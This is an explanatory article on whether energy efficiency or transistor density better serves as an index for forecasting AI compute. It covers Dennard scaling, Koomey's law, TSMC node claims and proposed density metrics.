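# Energy efficiency or transistor density as an index for forecasting AI hardware

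## What are the two indices, and what must a forecasting index do?

Training or running a large artificial intelligence (AI) model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and researchers call the capacity to do it "compute". Specialised chips provide compute, which is one of the main inputs to AI progress, so people who forecast AI usually begin by forecasting hardware. For decades, forecasting hardware meant extrapolating transistor density, the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip) that manufacturers could fit into a given space. Transistor density has been a poorer guide to what a chip can do since the mid-2000s, and some analysts now prefer to extrapolate energy efficiency, the amount of computation a chip performs for each unit of energy.

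A forecasting index is a quantity that engineers have measured for years and that forecasters use to predict something else. To estimate how much AI compute will exist in 2030, and at what price, a forecaster fits a trend to the index and extends it, hoping that the amount and price of compute will move with the index.

### The units, on one chip

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is the number of these it performs per second, or FLOP/s. Energy is measured in joules, and power, the rate at which a device uses energy, is measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second, so the seconds cancel and FLOP/s per watt is the same quantity as FLOP per joule. Engineers also call it performance per watt.

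One example is the B200, a data-centre chip from NVIDIA, the largest supplier of AI chips. NVIDIA (2026) lists its peak speed as 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16, a number format that uses 16 bits per number. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that works only when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Without it, the peak is half as high, 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The chip's thermal design power (TDP), the manufacturer's power rating, is up to 1,000 watts. Dividing the peak speed without sparsity by 1,000 watts gives 2.25 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

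Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. The B200 has 208 billion transistors, and *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) gives its area as a little over 1,600 square millimetres, which works out to about 130 million transistors per square millimetre. Performance per dollar is the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys, excluding running costs. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price of a chip from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, between $30,000 and $40,000, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's fastest AI chip ever could cost a rather reasonable $40,000*. At $35,000, the B200 delivers about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.

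These three quantities can grow at quite different rates, even over a single generation. The B200's predecessor, the H100, has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre on Tirumala and Wong's numbers, so density rose by about a third. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI hardware, put the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, so efficiency rose by about 60%. Performance per dollar rose by about 90% on Epoch AI's late-2024 estimates, which are for the GB200, a close sibling of the B200. A forecast that used the growth of any one of the three to predict another would have been noticeably wrong.

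### Two laws and a conversion

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, estimated in 1965 that the number doubled every year, and he revised the period to two years in 1975. Over ten years, the original rate multiplies the number by 1,024 and the revised rate by 32. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore based his original estimate on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, and extended the line through them to 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

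Moore counted transistors per chip, and that number can rise just because the chip gets bigger. Transistor density excludes this effect because it counts transistors per unit area. The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100, but most of the increase comes from its larger area, because NVIDIA builds each B200 from two large pieces of silicon instead of one.

Koomey's law is the corresponding observation for energy efficiency. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that computations per joule doubled about every 1.57 years from the 1940s to about 2000. Growth has been slower since.

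Some people state a trend as a percentage per year and others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, then after T years it stands at (1 + g)ᵀ times its starting value. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 40% growth a year, the doubling time T is 0.693 / 0.336, or about 2.1 years. The annual growth rate for a given doubling time is g = 2^(1/T) − 1. Researchers usually estimate the growth rate with a regression. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve of the form Y = αe^(βt) to NVIDIA chips released since 2007. The natural logarithm of Y is then a straight line in time with slope β, the annual growth rate is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β.

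Converting doubling times to annual rates can reveal inconsistencies in a source. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the efficiency gain of leading chips as roughly 40% a year and also as a doubling about every 2.7 years. These can't both be right, because doubling every 2.7 years is a gain of 29% a year. Epoch's 2024 analysis paired 40% with a doubling time of two years, which is consistent. But according to the overview, the B200 performs about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from four years earlier. That is a gain of 32% a year, which is closer to the slower rate. Extrapolating from the B200 in 2024 to 2030 gives about 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule at the faster rate and 1.1 × 10¹³ at the slower one.

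### From an index to a forecast of AI

Getting from any of these indices to a statement about AI takes several steps:

index → chip performance → cost and quantity of compute → training compute → capability

A forecaster using energy efficiency starts by multiplying FLOP per joule by watts to get FLOP/s. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures for the top NVIDIA data-centre chip of each year, FP16 efficiency grew 55.4% a year and rated power grew 8.6%. Together these imply that speed grew 68.8% a year (1.554 × 1.086 = 1.688), almost exactly the 68.7% they found. So a forecaster who has the efficiency trend still needs to estimate watts per chip. Transistor density can't be converted to speed with a similar formula, because extra transistors add speed only if the designer can power them and put them to use.

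The forecaster next needs to know which resource is scarce. A billion dollars buys about 28,600 B200s at $35,000 each, with a combined peak of 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* puts the "all-in" power draw at roughly 1.7 kilowatts per chip, which presumably includes a share of the surrounding equipment, so the purchase needs about 49 megawatts. A buyer with the money but only 25 megawatts can run half of the chips. The right index to extrapolate is FLOP per joule for that buyer, and performance per dollar for a buyer with spare electricity and a tight budget.

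Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. It depends on how long the chips run and on their utilisation, which is the speed they reach on a real workload divided by the peak speed on the data sheet. If the billion dollars' worth of B200s ran for 100 days at 40% utilisation (both numbers are assumed), they would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The step to capability is the least reliable, because better algorithms get more out of the same training compute and FLOP/s is an incomplete measure even of the hardware. An entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its research, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch's measure of the capacity to run agents also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A perfect forecast of FLOP/s would have underestimated growth in that capacity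 by a factor of about 1.8.

### Five tests for an index

An index can be excellent for one of these steps and useless for another. Still, some properties are desirable whatever the target.

1. People measure it the same way each time. The B200's 2.25 × 10¹² FLOP per joule becomes 9 × 10¹² if one counts operations in FP4, a 4-bit format, and 1.3 × 10¹² if one keeps FP16 but divides by SemiAnalysis' all-in power. Any of these conventions will do for a trend, provided that nobody switches halfway along. Prices are harder to pin down. Google and Amazon have built their chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch estimated what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, and it acknowledges that this flatters them against NVIDIA.

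2. Its trend is stable. Epoch found that the performance an average dollar of AI chip spending buys has grown about 49% a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. But growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which the figure roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Twelve quarters that contain one big jump are thin support for a forecast to 2030, and Epoch's 90% confidence interval, 36% to 66% a year, covers only the uncertainty in fitting the line.

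3. Forecasters can know it ahead of the target. There is little point in an index that is as hard to foresee as the thing it stands in for. Moore's law did well on this for a long time, partly because the semiconductor industry planned by it. Chip designers also publish roadmaps, though these may leave out the number one wants: the plan to 2027 that Tirumala and Wong presented gave memory configurations and link speeds for NVIDIA's coming Rubin chips, and no power ratings, transistor counts or prices.

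4. A mechanism ties it to the target. Two trends can run in parallel for decades and then part. Density and performance ran together under Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, and the rule failed around 2005. Performance per dollar is tied to the cost of compute almost by definition, but a price reflects more than technology. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* implies a gross margin of about 80% on each chip. A serious competitor could force the price down by half without anyone having improved a single transistor.

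5. Nobody can easily inflate it by redefining it. NVIDIA advertises 25 times the energy efficiency of the H100 for the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of 72 Blackwell chips. On dense FP16 arithmetic per rated watt the gain is about 1.5 times.

The 25-fold figure is NVIDIA's projection for one job, serving a language model of 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to users who want quick replies. NVIDIA compares a single rack with the 65 racks of air-cooled H100s needed to match its output. In the throughput chart that Tirumala and Wong showed for this kind of job, the GB200 ran in FP4 and the Hopper-generation chip in FP8, so the number format changed along with the chip, the network and the cooling. A customer with exactly that job may see a gain of about this size, but a forecaster who extrapolated it would be assuming a similar set of one-off changes every two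 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", the popular name for the rapid growth in the performance of NVIDIA's AI chips, for the same reason. Its figures switch from FP16 for older chips to FP4 for recent ones, and they estimate that this shows nearly twice the progress they find themselves.

### Who favours which index

The case for efficiency is strongest if electricity is what limits AI. Total computing speed is then available power times FLOP per joule, so a forecaster needs neither prices nor transistor counts. Koomey's work supplied the long historical trend in efficiency. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, makes a recent version of the argument. It quotes ASML, whose business is making the machines that print the smallest transistors, as warning investors that "energy use could set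 a ceiling on training capability".

"Watt's law" holds that AI capability scales with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system. CSIS says it is neither a law of physics nor a guaranteed schedule. Its measure of efficiency is tokens per joule, where a token is a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. This differs from FLOP per joule. A company can raise tokens per joule by writing better software or switching to a smaller model, without changing the chips. That makes the measure closer to what users want but considerably harder to extrapolate.

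Forecasters who stay with density argue that shrinking transistors has driven much of the past improvement in both efficiency and cost, so if shrinking stops, those trends should eventually slow too. Epoch's overview gives this argument some support. It lists three main sources of recent progress (better chip designs, higher density and lower-precision number formats), and Epoch judges that the number formats have little or no room left to shrink.

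Many AI forecasters prefer performance per dollar because AI companies have budgets. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry, also treats it as the deciding factor in whether a buyer upgrades. Epoch estimates that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. The choice between dollars and joules may matter less than it seems, because Epoch finds that performance per dollar and per joule have improved at about the same rate, so the power used per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat. However, Del Sozzo and colleagues, looking only at NVIDIA's data-centre chips, find that performance per watt has grown faster than performance per dollar.

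## Why did transistor density stop predicting performance, and what does it still predict?

Until the mid-2000s, forecasters could roughly calculate a future chip's speed and energy use from its transistor density, because shrinking transistors improved all three together by factors that engineers knew in advance. The calculation assumed that engineers could lower the voltage with each shrink, which they mostly could no longer do after around 2005. Density kept rising, but each doubling improved speed and energy use much less than before. Density is still a good guide to how much memory fits on a chip, but it is now a poor guide to speed, energy use and price.

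### What shrinking used to do

The control terminal of a transistor is called the gate. Turning the transistor on means charging the gate and the wires attached to it up to a voltage V, and turning it off means draining that charge away. The capacitance C measures how much charge they hold per volt. One full cycle uses an amount of energy equal to C·V², so a transistor that goes through f cycles per second uses a power of

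P = C·V²·f

Chip designers also multiply by the share of transistors that switch in each cycle, a share that can be treated as constant here. Because the voltage is squared, halving it cuts the energy used per cycle to a quarter.

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers divide a transistor's voltage and all its dimensions by the same factor k.

1. The length and width both fall by k, so the area falls by k² and density rises by k².
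2. Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer under it. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k.
3. The energy per switch, C·V², falls by k from the capacitance and by k² from the voltage, which makes k³.
4. The transistor also gets faster. It has k² less charge to move and k times less current to move it with, so each switch takes k times less time and f can rise by k.
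5. The power per transistor therefore falls by k³ and rises by k, a net fall of k². Since k² as many transistors now fit into each square millimetre, the power per unit of area stays the same.

The scaling factor k was usually about 1.4 from one generation to the next. At that value, density rises 1.96-fold, the energy per switch falls to 36% of its old value, and the clock (the signal that paces the chip) runs 1.4 times faster. A chip of the same size then performs 2.7 times as many switches per second while drawing the same power.

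Density worked as an index because energy efficiency rises predictably with it. When density rises by k², efficiency rises by k³, so efficiency grows as density to the power 1.5. If density doubles every two years, efficiency should double every 1.33 years. Koomey and colleagues measured a somewhat longer doubling time of 1.57 years.

Engineers did not always follow Dennard's recipe, and for years they kept the supply at 5 volts while everything else shrank. Transistors sped up by k² per generation instead of k, but the energy per switch fell only by k, and power per unit of area rose by k³. Chipmakers could tolerate this increase because early chips ran so cool. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, used half a watt, and by the mid-2000s a desktop processor used about 100 watts. Even in its best decades, density was an imperfect guide to energy use.

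### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a level called the threshold voltage. Below the threshold, the current falls exponentially with gate voltage but doesn't reach zero. The current that still flows at zero gate voltage is called leakage, and it wastes power even when the transistor is idle.

Physics limits how sharply a transistor's current can fall as the gate voltage changes. In a conventional transistor, electrons need enough thermal energy to cross a barrier, which the gate raises or lowers. At room temperature, thermal energy corresponds to about 26 millivolts, so changing the current tenfold takes a gate voltage change of at least 26 × ln 10, or about 60 millivolts. Live Trading News' *The Race for Low-Power AI Hardware*, a guide for investors, calls this the Boltzmann limit and says it is why chip voltages stopped falling. Shrinking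 the transistor doesn't lower the limit, which depends on temperature rather than size.

Suppose a transistor has a threshold of 0.42 volts. At 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current, its leakage is seven factors of ten below the current at the threshold. Dennard's recipe with k = 1.4 lowers the threshold to 0.30 volts, which leaves only five factors of ten. Each transistor now leaks about 100 times as much, and nearly twice as many fit in the same area. Engineers could accept increases like this while leakage was a negligible part of a chip's power, but eventually it grew too large.

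Keeping the threshold voltage fixed also keeps the supply voltage up, because a transistor slows down as the gap between the two shrinks. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates the breakdown of Dennard scaling to about 2006 and describes the resulting "power wall", which held processors to about 4 gigahertz (4 billion cycles per second). Intel had already cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, because of the power wall in 2004, and the magazine *Asterisk* dates the plateau in clock speeds to the same year.

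The table compares the effects of shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 when the voltage also falls and when the voltage and clock speed both stay the same.

| | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage and clock stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | × 1.96 | × 1.96 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.36 | × 0.71 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per mm² | × 1 | × 1.4 |

In the right-hand column, density still rises by a factor of k² but efficiency rises by only k, so efficiency now grows as the square root of density. Doubling density made a chip 2.8 times as efficient under the old rule, but makes it only 1.4 times as efficient under the new one.

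The gap between the old rule and the square-root rule compounds as density rises. A forecaster in 2005 who expected density to double every two years would have predicted a 32-fold rise by 2015. For that rise, the old rule predicts a 181-fold gain in efficiency, while the square-root rule predicts a gain of less than 6-fold. Even with a perfect density forecast, the old rule would have overstated the efficiency gain by a factor of 32.

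Real chips fall between the two columns. Voltages have fallen slowly since 2005, and the processors in AI data centres now run at a little under one volt. Manufacturers have reshaped the transistor to leak less current, and designers have found ways to do more arithmetic with each switch. The number of transistors per square millimetre doesn't measure any of these improvements.

### Do extra transistors help if they use as much energy as before?

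If the figures in the right-hand column are right and cooling doesn't improve, power per square millimetre rises by 40% a generation, so after five generations a chip could run only about 19% of its transistors at full speed at any one time. Engineers call the idle remainder "dark silicon". On this argument, if power is the limit, doubling the density without reducing the energy per switch only adds dark silicon.

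But designers can run all the transistors more slowly. Over a modest range, a chip that runs 10% slower needs roughly 10% less voltage. Power is C·V²·f, so it then varies with the cube of the speed. A designer with twice as many transistors and the same power budget does best by running them all at 79% of the old speed (because 2 × 0.79³ is about 1), which raises total throughput by 59%.

The cube rule seems to be a fair approximation, based on manufacturers' figures. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, says its 2-nanometre process can either run 10–15% faster at the same power or use 25–30% less power at the same speed, according to Money.bg's *Половин век чиповете се подчиняваха на Закона на Мур за чиповете*. Under the cube rule, a 10% speed gain at equal power should correspond to a 25% power saving at equal speed, and a 15% gain to a 34% saving.

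So density can still raise performance under a power limit, but only while the voltage can keep falling. Each such doubling lowers the voltage by another 21%, and three of them would take a chip from 0.8 volts to 0.4, close to the threshold voltage, where transistors become very slow. The designer also needs twice as many transistors to get 59% more work, which only makes sense if transistors are getting cheaper.

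Designers have also used the extra transistors for more processor cores and for memory, most of which is idle at any given moment. In AI chips, many went into circuits that only multiply matrices, which use less energy per operation than general-purpose circuits. Dark silicon is therefore less wasteful than it sounds, but how much a new transistor helps now depends on what the designer does with it.

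### How fast density is rising now

The Belgian research centre imec publishes a long-range plan for chip manufacturing. DonanımHaber's *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası* reports that the density of logic circuits, which calculate rather than store data, grew by about 50% a year from 1998 to 2010 and has grown markedly more slowly since. At 50% a year, density doubles every 1.7 years.

Density growth in recent commercial chips looks very slow by comparison. Apple's M1 laptop processor, released in late 2020, used TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Five years later, the densest chips on sale, made on the 3-nanometre processes that followed, were only about 35% denser, which is growth of 6% a year. At Moore's pace of a doubling every two years, they would have been more than five times as dense.

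The comparison is a little unfair, because the M1 was ahead of the trend and the five years end just before the next process, 2-nanometre, arrived in products. TechSpot's *AMD launches Zen 6 Epyc 9006 series with up to 256 cores* (2026) reports that AMD's first server processors on that process are now shipping. But TSMC advertises a density gain of only about 15% for it. If chips achieve the full gain, density will have grown 55% in the six years since the M1, or 7.6% a year.

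Memory density has improved less. Chips store the data they are working on in SRAM, a fast memory that usually uses six ordinary transistors per bit. TSMC and Intel both claim about 38 million bits of SRAM per square millimetre for their newest processes, a little under 20% more than before. That gain followed a long period in which SRAM barely shrank.

The slow progress of SRAM probably explains why whole chips fall so far short of the manufacturers' claims. TSMC advertised up to 70% more logic density for its 3-nanometre process than for its 5-nanometre one. If memory and other circuits that don't shrink take up 37% of a 5-nanometre chip's area, moving the chip to the new process shrinks the other 63% by a factor of 1.7. The chip ends up at 74% of its former size, and its density rises by 35%. The 37% was chosen to fit, but it is plausible. According to Digital Trends' *The death of Moore's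 Law is finally starting to stink*, cache, which is SRAM that holds frequently used data, takes 40% to 70% of the transistors on a typical processor.

The trend in transistors per chip is more disputed. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) charts the number of transistors on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, from 1975 to 2025. It compares the average for each year, and a line fitted to the whole period, with a line that doubles every two years. Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

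An automated analysis, The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), reached a different answer. It fitted a trend to a public list of microprocessors from 1970 to 2026 and found a doubling time of 2.12 years. Splitting the list at 2009 gave 2.08 years for the earlier chips and 2.44 for the later ones. The difference was not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six (p = 0.16).

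This is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The later part of the list mixes phone chips, graphics processors and server products made of several pieces of silicon, so its points scatter widely and a test can easily miss a real slowdown. The 95% confidence interval for the later doubling time runs from 1.96 to 3.24 years, which includes both Moore's two years and the estimate of Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, who said in late 2023 that the industry was doubling "closer to every three years", according to Money.bg.

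Koomey and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released the MIT Processor Database on 17 November 2026 (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*), giving the public better data on CPUs and graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that most AI runs on). The team plans to add other kinds of chip, and a journal is still reviewing the accompanying article. Koomey's chart draws on this database but shows transistors per chip rather than density.

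### Node names and multi-chip packages

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and name it with what looks like a length, such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometres. The names once matched a real dimension on the chip, but they are now closer to model numbers.

If node names were lengths, going from 3 nanometres to 2 would raise density by (3/2)², or 2.25-fold. TSMC claims about 1.15-fold. The imec plan shows the same gap over a longer period. Its node names fall to 0.2 nanometres in 2043 and lower still in 2046. Going from 2 nanometres to 0.2 would raise density 100-fold, but the plan's total gain is 10- to 12-fold. The metal pitch, which is the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next, is due to fall from 24–26 nanometres to 12–16, which contributes a factor of about 3.2. Most of the remaining gain comes from stacking transistors on top of one another and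 from closer coordination between circuit designers and process engineers. If the total gain takes twenty years, density will grow by about 12% or 13% a year.

Extrapolating transistor counts can also mislead a forecaster because the count rises when a manufacturer puts more silicon in a package. The machines that print chips can expose only about 860 square millimetres at once, so a manufacturer that wants a bigger chip has to join several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package, as NVIDIA did for the B200. Doubling the number of dies doubles the transistor count and roughly doubles the power, but leaves the density unchanged. The package performs more operations, but each uses about the same energy as before, apart from what the link between the dies consumes.

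Stacking dies vertically is harder to classify. Two layers put twice as many transistors above each square millimetre of circuit board, which one could reasonably call higher density, but the transistors themselves are no smaller. Heat from both layers also has to escape through the same area, so stacking suits parts that run cool. AMD, for instance, stacks extra cache on some of its processors, as Digital Trends describes.

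### What TSMC promises for each node

TSMC publishes targets for each new process relative to an earlier one. The next table lists the density increase it claims and the power it says a circuit will save at the same speed. The fourth column converts the power saving into an efficiency gain. For example, a chip that uses 30% less power for the same work is 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as efficient. The last column shows the efficiency gain that the square-root rule predicts from the density claim alone.

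| Process and baseline | Density gain claimed | Power saved at equal speed | Efficiency gain | Gain predicted from density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 (5 nm), against N7 | 80%, logic | 30% | 1.43× | 1.34× |
| N3 (3 nm), against N5 | up to 70%, logic | 25–30% | 1.33–1.43× | 1.30× |
| N2 (2 nm), against N3E, a revised N3 | 15%, whole chip | 25–30% | 1.33–1.43× | 1.07× |
| A16 (1.6 nm), against N2P, a revised N2 | 7–10%, whole chip | 15–20% | 1.18–1.25× | 1.03–1.05× |
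| A14 (1.4 nm), against N2 | 20%, logic | 25–30% | 1.33–1.43× | 1.10× |

Density improved more than efficiency at first. From N7 to N3, the claimed gains multiply to about 3.1 times the logic density and 1.9 to 2.0 times the efficiency. From N3 through N2 to A14, efficiency improves more, rising 1.8- to 2.0-fold while density rises about 1.4-fold.

Part of the reversal comes from how TSMC reports its figures. Its claims for N5 and N3 cover only logic, while those for N2 and A16 cover a whole chip, including memory, which shrinks more slowly. N2's logic alone would show a larger gain. But whole-chip density rose by about 35% in products from N5 to N3, so density gains have slowed on that measure too. The power savings have continued except at A16.

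The last column shows that shrinking transistors accounts for little of the recent savings. The square-root rule comes close to TSMC's claims for N5 and N3, but for N2 it predicts a saving of 7%, while TSMC claims at least 33%. N2 probably saves more because it changes the shape of the transistor. The gate wraps all the way around thin ribbons of silicon, which gives it better control over the current and lets the transistor work at a lower voltage. A16 moves the power-supply wires to the back of the chip, where they can be thicker and waste less power. Density figures alone would give a forecaster no reason to expect either saving.

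All of these figures come from TSMC itself. It measures the savings on test circuits at equal speed, but most of its customers use some of the improvement to gain speed instead. The density claims also warrant caution, as the gap between 70% and 35% shows.

### The case for density, point by point

Density has some advantages as an index. Anyone with a microscope can check it, the industry plans it years ahead, and it determines how much memory a chip can hold. Increases in density have also historically lowered the cost of a transistor and therefore the price of computing.

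Transistor density has the considerable advantage of being a physical count, so unlike efficiency figures, it doesn't depend on the number format, the software or the task. But it does depend on the chip's design as well as the manufacturing process. SRAM packs transistors more tightly than most logic does: at 38 million bits per square millimetre and six transistors per bit, it reaches about 228 million transistors per square millimetre, well above the B200's average of 130 million. Adding cache to a chip can therefore raise its density without any advance in manufacturing. The B200 is about a third denser than the H100, although TSMC makes both on variants of the same process family.

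Roadmaps publish targets for transistor density in advance. The best-known is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which industry engineers compile. In late 2021, it scheduled a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nanometres for 2028. Four years later, it had moved that milestone back five years, to 2033, with 7 nanometres to follow in 2034.

The roadmap attributes the delay partly to manufacturers finding ways to fit circuits into less space without finer wires, such as moving the power supply to the back of the chip. Advanced packaging has also reduced the pressure to shrink. The industry may have taken the easier gains first and left the harder ones for later, or progress may be levelling off. Asterisk reported that Paolo Gargini, who chaired the roadmap, expected the light-based printing of chips to reach its limits around 2029. The current schedule,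 however, has wires getting finer for five years after that.

Which reading is right hardly matters to a forecaster, because a roadmap that slips by five years over a four-year period is little help in predicting 2030. Density is also no longer the only measure available in advance, since TSMC announces a process's power savings at the same time as its density.

**Density predicts on-chip memory most reliably.** A chip's SRAM capacity is the area given to SRAM multiplied by bits per square millimetre, so a forecast of SRAM density is very nearly a forecast of capacity. A 100-megabyte cache (800 million bits) takes about 21 square millimetres at 38 million bits per square millimetre, and would have taken about 25 on the previous generation.

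SRAM capacity also affects energy use. Live Trading News points out that fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it, and a chip that can keep more numbers in SRAM needs fewer fetches from off-chip memory. Slow growth in SRAM density could therefore limit future efficiency gains, which a forecaster looking only at FLOP per joule could miss.

But AI models are far too big for SRAM, and most of their data sits in DRAM, a denser and slower memory on separate chips. DRAM density is doubling only about once a decade, or 7% a year. Manufacturers have been adding capacity by stacking DRAM chips in layers. The rate at which data can move matters at least as much. Asterisk reported around 2023 that peak DRAM bandwidth had grown 30-fold in twenty years, while computing speed had grown 90,000-fold. A forecaster can learn little about this rate from the density of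 the logic or the DRAM.

**Transistor density drives cost.** The cost of a transistor is the cost of a square millimetre of working silicon divided by the number of transistors on it. As long as a square millimetre costs about the same from one generation to the next, doubling the density halves the cost of a transistor. Moore's original argument in 1965 was about cost. He tracked the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest.

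Higher density also no longer means cheaper transistors. According to Asterisk, which drew on figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre node, and has risen since. Newer processes need more steps and more expensive machines, so each square millimetre of silicon costs more. At N2, density rises by 15%, so if the cost per square millimetre rises by more than that, each transistor becomes more expensive.

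The price of an AI chip is even less closely tied to transistor density. By Epoch AI's estimate, everything in a B200 except the memory costs about $3,200 to produce, including the logic dies and packaging. Halving the cost of every logic transistor would therefore save NVIDIA less than $1,600 per chip. The chip sells for about $35,000, so its price would drop by less than 5% even if NVIDIA passed on the whole saving.

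### Attempts to repair the index

Engineers have known for years that node names mislead, and they have proposed several replacements. Intel's Mark Bohr suggested in 2017 that every manufacturer report the density of a standard mix of two common circuits:

density = 0.6 × (transistors per mm² in a NAND gate) + 0.4 × (transistors per mm² in a flip-flop)

Bohr's formula measures the density of a fixed mix of NAND gates, which are among the simplest logic circuits, and flip-flops, which each hold a single bit. Because the mix is fixed, a designer can't improve the score by adding cache. Bohr wanted manufacturers to report the size of an SRAM cell separately. The formula allows a fair comparison between two factories' processes, but it doesn't describe any chip that someone could buy. The overall density of those chips has risen more slowly than the density of their logic.

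Gargini proposed a three-number label: the distance between neighbouring gates, the distance between neighbouring wires, and the number of layers of transistors. His scheme replaces the fictional length in a node name with two real ones, and it counts extra layers separately instead of including them only in the density.

In 2020, *A Density Metric for Semiconductor Technology*, by H.-S. Philip Wong and colleagues, proposed describing a technology by three densities, written as [D_L, D_M, D_C]. Per square millimetre, D_L is the number of logic transistors, D_M is the number of bits of main memory (usually DRAM), and D_C is the number of connections between the memory and the logic. The paper gave [38M, 383M, 12K] for the leading technology of the time, meaning 38 million transistors, 383 million bits and 12,000 connections.

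The metric tracks logic, memory and connections because a computer needs all three. Adding logic doesn't help much if the memory is too small to hold the data or there are too few connections to deliver it. Tracking all three would show DRAM falling behind logic. It would also capture better packaging, which adds connections without shrinking transistors. Since so much AI work consists of moving data, this improves on transistors per square millimetre.

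The three-number density metric has two weaknesses as a forecasting index. First, a forecaster must extrapolate three trends with no agreed formula for combining them, and the right weights differ between jobs. Training a model depends heavily on arithmetic, while generating text for a user often depends on memory and connections. The second, more basic weakness is that none of the three numbers includes voltage. Two processes with identical densities could differ by 30% in the energy they use for the same work, which is about the saving TSMC claims for N2. To predict how much computing a given amount of power can support, a forecaster would also need the energy per operation, whose trend has been measured back to the 1940s.

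## How well did the long-run efficiency trend predict later computers?

Koomey's law closely fitted the data on earlier computers but predicted later ones poorly, because the doubling time for energy efficiency lengthened from 1.57 years to about 2.6 years after 2000. A forecaster who extrapolated the old rate from 2000 to 2025 would have overestimated the efficiency gain by a factor of about 80. Extrapolating Moore's two-year doubling over the same period would have overestimated transistor counts by a factor of about three.

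### How Koomey and colleagues measured the trend

*Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) covers computers from ENIAC, announced in 1946, to the desktops, laptops and servers of 2009. For each computer, the researchers divided the number of computations it could perform in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so efficiency has the same doubling time whether it is measured per kilowatt-hour or per joule.

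An earlier version, *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2009), lists 76 machines with the figures for each. Most of the performance data came from the economist William Nordhaus, who had combined several benchmarks into one measure of computations per second. A "computation" here is a unit of that measure, not a FLOP. If a machine was missing from Nordhaus's list, the team estimated its performance from that of a similar machine on the list, using the ratio of the two machines' scores on another benchmark.

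The team used measured power because the rating printed on a computer's power supply is generally two to three times what the machine typically draws. US Army surveys supplied figures for the early computers. Koomey measured some old home computers himself at Microsoft's archive, and he put a few newer ones under load by opening 15 browser windows in quick succession. For several machines from around 2001, the team had only idle power, so it added 20 watts to those figures.

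ENIAC drew 150 kilowatts and managed 437 computations per kilowatt-hour, or one for every 8,200 joules. A Dell desktop from 2009 drew 74 watts and managed 9 × 10¹⁴, about two trillion times as many. The line that the team fitted through all 76 machines is

ln(computations per kWh) = 0.4402 × year − 849.3

and ln 2 / 0.4402 gives the doubling time of 1.57 years. The 95% confidence interval on the slope corresponds to 1.53 to 1.62 years, and the line accounts for 98.3% of the variation in the data.

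That last number makes the fit look better than it is. When data rise by a factor of a trillion, almost any steady upward line will account for most of the variation. The typical machine is still above or below the line by a factor of about 3.4. The machines are also unevenly spread over time, with 30 of the 76 dating from 2000 or later and only three from 1964 to 1980.

The study also provides little evidence about the type of chip that now runs AI. Three of the computers had powerful graphics processors, and for those the team counted the graphics processor's electricity use but not its computations.

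### The slowdown was already in the data

In 2011, Koomey and colleagues described efficiency doubling about every year and a half as the long-term industry trend, and they fully expected the improvements to continue. Koomey later explained in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that he hadn't examined the years after 2000 in detail. When he reexamined the same data, he found a doubling time of 2.6 years for that period.

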